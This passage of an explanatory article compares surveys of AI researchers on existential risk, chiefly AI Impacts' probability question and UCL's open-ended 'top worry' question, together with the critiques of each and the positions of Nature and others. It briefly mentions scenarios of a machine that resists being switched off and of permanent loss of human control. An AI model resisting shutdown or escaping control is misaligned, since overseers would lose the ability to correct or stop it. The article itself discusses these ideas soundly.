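Use also varies with career stage. In Springer Nature's survey, around 48% of researchers with less than three years' experience often used AI to gather information and edit papers, compared with around 34% of those with twenty years or more. A survey that reached more professors would find less use for that reason alone. However, these figures are hard to reconcile with the published overall share of nearly 50%, which is possible only if mid-career researchers use AI more than either group or if the figures measure slightly different things.

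OpenAI's respondents had both applied for the company's ChatGPT plan and volunteered for a survey about AI. They estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (roughly, "580,000 ChatGPT messages reveal how scientists use AI"; 许, 2026) reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such estimates, because people judge their own productivity poorly and AI enthusiasts judge theirs even worse. About 45% of the respondents said they had to spend time checking or correcting AI's answers.

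In the Google survey, 89% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall. Someone who saves seven hours a week and spends a quarter of that time checking is left with a little over five hours.

The OpenAI study also examined messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. These are better evidence than its survey because they show what people did without relying on their memory or candour. More than half of the average scientist's research messages concerned reading or writing, and only 0.4% asked ChatGPT to carry out a piece of research from start to finish. More than a quarter of the scientists had used it to assess manuscripts, according to Xu, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. One weakness is that software sorted the messages to protect the scientists'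 privacy, so no one could check the sorting by reading them.

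## How the surveys present scientific opinion on AI risk

In Nature's surveys, "risk" mostly means damage to research or to public information. In June 2026, 63% of respondents said the risks of using AI to analyse data and scientific literature outweighed the benefits. A scientist could agree because she expects wrong results, without having any view on whether AI might escape human control.

Irene Kaplow, the computational biologist who praised AI in 2023, illustrates this meaning of the word. Now at Carnegie Mellon University, she told Nature in June 2026 that researchers aren't sceptical enough, because they often use AI tools without fully understanding their limitations. She often uses Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome to study the stretches of DNA that control when and where a gene is active. If such software points to the wrong stretch, a laboratory can waste months on it.

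Some of the worries in the September 2023 survey went beyond research. In 2026, Nature's reporters summarized these as misinformation, entrenched bias and rising unemployment. But none of the reported results from Nature's surveys concerns *existential risk*, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future.

The lack of such a result doesn't mean that scientists are unconcerned. If a closed list omits extinction, respondents can't select it, however many of them worry about it. Finding out what scientists think about extinction requires asking them about it directly, or asking a question open enough for them to raise it themselves. Two teams have done this with large groups of AI researchers.

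### A probability and a top worry

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Among other things, it asked them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of them put it at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

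The 5% is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked by size. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* presents it as a belief that researchers share, but many gave a much higher or lower number. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

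The survey asked about the long-run effects of machines that could outperform humans at every task, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48% (about a third of all respondents) still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL), asked researchers to name a worry about AI instead of giving a number. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran for a month in summer 2024. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% finished it, and the 4,260 people in the final analysis are 4.3% of those invited, so self-selection could be as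 large a problem as in Nature's 2023 survey.

The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" was open-ended, and 3,718 respondents answered it. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up categories, which the team refined to 51 and applied to all the answers. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%, or about 126 people. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values and stay under human control.

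The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team divided answers into categories. Besides alignment and control, the table has separate entries for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). With existential risk, these add up to 12%, which would be more than any single category. But 12% is a maximum, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories, and some people who wrote about safety or advanced AI may not have meant a catastrophe.

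### How one person could give both answers

The surveys don't contradict each other, even though half of AI researchers take extinction seriously in one and only 3% do in the other. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, but be more bothered by fake videos, which she is nearly certain are already misleading voters.

A researcher could think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about fake videos. In the AI Impacts survey, which asks for a probability, she would be among the half of respondents who gave 5% or more. In the UCL survey, which asks for the one thing that most worries her, she would be among the 97% who did not name existential risk. If every AI researcher shared her views, AI Impacts would find that all of them gave extinction at least a 5% chance, and UCL would find that none named it as their top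 worry.

Conversely, Ana's colleague Ben puts the chance of extinction at 1% but has no other worries about AI. He would be among the 3% in UCL's survey but not among the half in AI Impacts' survey.

A probability in a questionnaire is weak evidence of how strongly someone feels about a risk, or of what they would want done about it. Ana may mean her 5% and still worry more about fake videos, even though a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. People don't usually rank their worries by multiplying probabilities and deaths. They tend to worry about what is close, what they can picture and what they might be able to change. Plenty of people accept that a nuclear war could happen in their lifetime and still worry more about their rent. It's also possible that Ana wrote down a small, round number without thinking much about it.

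Ana's case shows that the two results can both be true, but not how many researchers think as she does, because nobody asked the same people both questions. AI Impacts did ask its respondents about nearer dangers, and more than half thought that AI's effect on misinformation deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. At least some of them must also have given extinction a chance of 5% or more.

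### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He declined after reading the questions, telling Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer" and that the survey focused on how much to worry, when the field needed careful analysis of each risk. He also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform humans at every task will eventually be built, which not every AI researcher expects.

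That assumption can change answers a lot. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do, should answer 10% when told to assume they will exist. Without the assumption, she should answer 5% (0.5 × 0.10), provided she sees no other route to catastrophe. Readers who take the 10% as her overall forecast will think she is twice as pessimistic as she is. This objection doesn't apply to the best-known result, because the question behind it was about AI advances in general, without the assumption.

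Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without saying how that would happen, what the AI could do or when the AI would exist. Two people who both answer 5% may therefore be thinking of different events, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus and a machine that resists being switched off. Van Erven also fears that such vague scenarios draw attention away from more urgent problems.

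Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She didn't want this to push out other questions and said that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Her reply addresses the complaint that the topic doesn't deserve a survey, but not van Erven's point that respondents had to fill in the scenario themselves. However, asking only about a more detailed scenario, such as a machine that resists being switched off, would have left out everyone who fears something else.

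Critics also point to the funding AI Impacts has received from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Grace said that her colleagues' beliefs about AI vary more than people think, and that she had written about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. The UCL team also has a point of view, and opens its paper by criticising AI safety research for putting speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones. In both cases, the wording of the questions is better evidence of bias than the opinions of the people who wrote them.

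Another criticism was that only a handful of people had answered the questions about extinction. Grace rejected this in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Two types of question mentioned extinction, and 97% of respondents got one type and 95% the other. AI Impacts assigned different versions of the questions at random, so the people who answered any one version should resemble the respondents as a whole, though not necessarily the researchers who never replied.

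Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was one of those who never replied. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people who get less email and people keen to be heard. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well have ranked the risks differently.

Even the format of a question can greatly change the probability people give. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment that the institute, which studies forecasting, published in 2023. Respondents who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. When they had to answer as "1 in X" and saw the odds of some other events for comparison, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to about 1 in 15 million.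 People asked for a percentage may write 1 or 5 to mean "unlikely". AI researchers work with probabilities and may be less easily swayed, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat AI Impacts' 5% as a precise measurement.

When people at AI companies estimate the chance of doom, they may not intend the number to be precise. An employee who says 10% may mean mainly that the technology is unprecedented and the uncertainty enormous, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Outsiders hear a safety warning, because almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The estimates are also about future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

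### What a "top worry" question hides

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and leaves them no room to describe the problem differently. An open-text question lets them do so. In the UCL survey, 5.1% wrote that hype worried them most and 5.4% named poor public understanding of AI, two concerns that a survey asking only about the probability of disaster would have missed.

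But people who can name only one worry have to leave out the others. In the UCL survey, respondents could also choose several harms from a list, and use of personal data without consent and cybercrime were among the top three. In the open-text answers, the figures were only 4.0% for privacy, 1.2% for security and 0.9% for fraud. Respondents considered these harms important when they saw them on a list, but few put one first. The same could be true of existential risk.

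No worry got much more than a tenth of the answers. Extinction got 3.4%, but that doesn't show that AI researchers dismiss it. Bias got only 4.5% and inequality 3.8%, yet a large majority of the same respondents worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others.

Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, called the result a "clear corrective" to media hype. She titled her article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The title goes further than the data, which show only that few researchers consider extinction their main worry. She is more careful in the article itself, where she writes that the 3% figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI, and that the language of existential risk has spread beyond Silicon Valley.

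Respondents' disagreement about risk also partly reflected different expectations of how capable AI will become. About half considered *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) inevitable. The survey left the term undefined, but it usually means AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was more likely to name hype, at 10% compared with 2%.

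### Nature's editorial position

Nature's editors took a side in this debate in June 2023, three months before the survey of 1,600 researchers appeared, with an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that talk of doomsday lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The editors wanted attention to go to harms that AI was already causing. According to Semafor, their examples included biased decisions, lost jobs and the misuse of facial recognition by autocratic governments.

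The editorial, which is an argument rather than a survey, mentions that many researchers and ethicists who had spoken to Nature were frustrated by the talk of doomsday. There is no way of knowing how many others held the opposite view. Even combined with the September survey, the editorial doesn't show that scientists consider existential risk a distraction, because no reported result from that survey addresses the point.

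Many prominent AI researchers disagree with the editors. AI experts and other public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The case for acting early is that nobody could correct the mistake after a permanent loss of control, whereas a government can repair a biased welfare system after discovering the bias. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2026 that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment. He added that "most people could die" in that case, Axios reports.

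The American think tank Brookings (2025) takes a position between the two. It recommends that policymakers and AI researchers spend most of their time on urgent present risks. But it also wants policymakers to understand the existential threat, because AI is moving towards human-level general ability.

The surveys offer only a little evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Many of AI Impacts' respondents took both extinction and misinformation seriously, so one person can worry about both. One subject may still crowd out the other in newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time.

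Events since 2023 support one part of the editorial and count against another. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories describe intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone, much like the race that Nature's editors feared. But they also ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In this case at least, a warning about loss of control came with a request for more government involvement.

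### Researchers' views on slowing down

In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This suggests widespread unease about the pace of development, but the evidence is weak for now because it is unclear who ran the survey, how many people it reached and how the question was worded.

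The wording matters because "slowing or stopping" covers very different policies. One researcher may want a few months of extra safety testing before each release, another may want a worldwide ban, and others may support a slowdown only if every country takes part. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow down, which is less than asking for a slowdown now.

Without knowing who answered in November, nobody can say whether the samples in that survey and UCL's 2024 survey are comparable, so the November result may not show a change of mind. About 40% of UCL's respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). Somebody content with the current pace would disagree with "as quickly as possible" but also reject a slowdown, so UCL's 40% probably includes people who would not have joined November's majority. If the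 samples are comparable, the real shift is therefore probably larger than the difference between the two figures.

A shift in researchers' opinions would not be surprising. Tech Brew points out that UCL's survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. According to the employees' statement, the leading companies believed by July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research.
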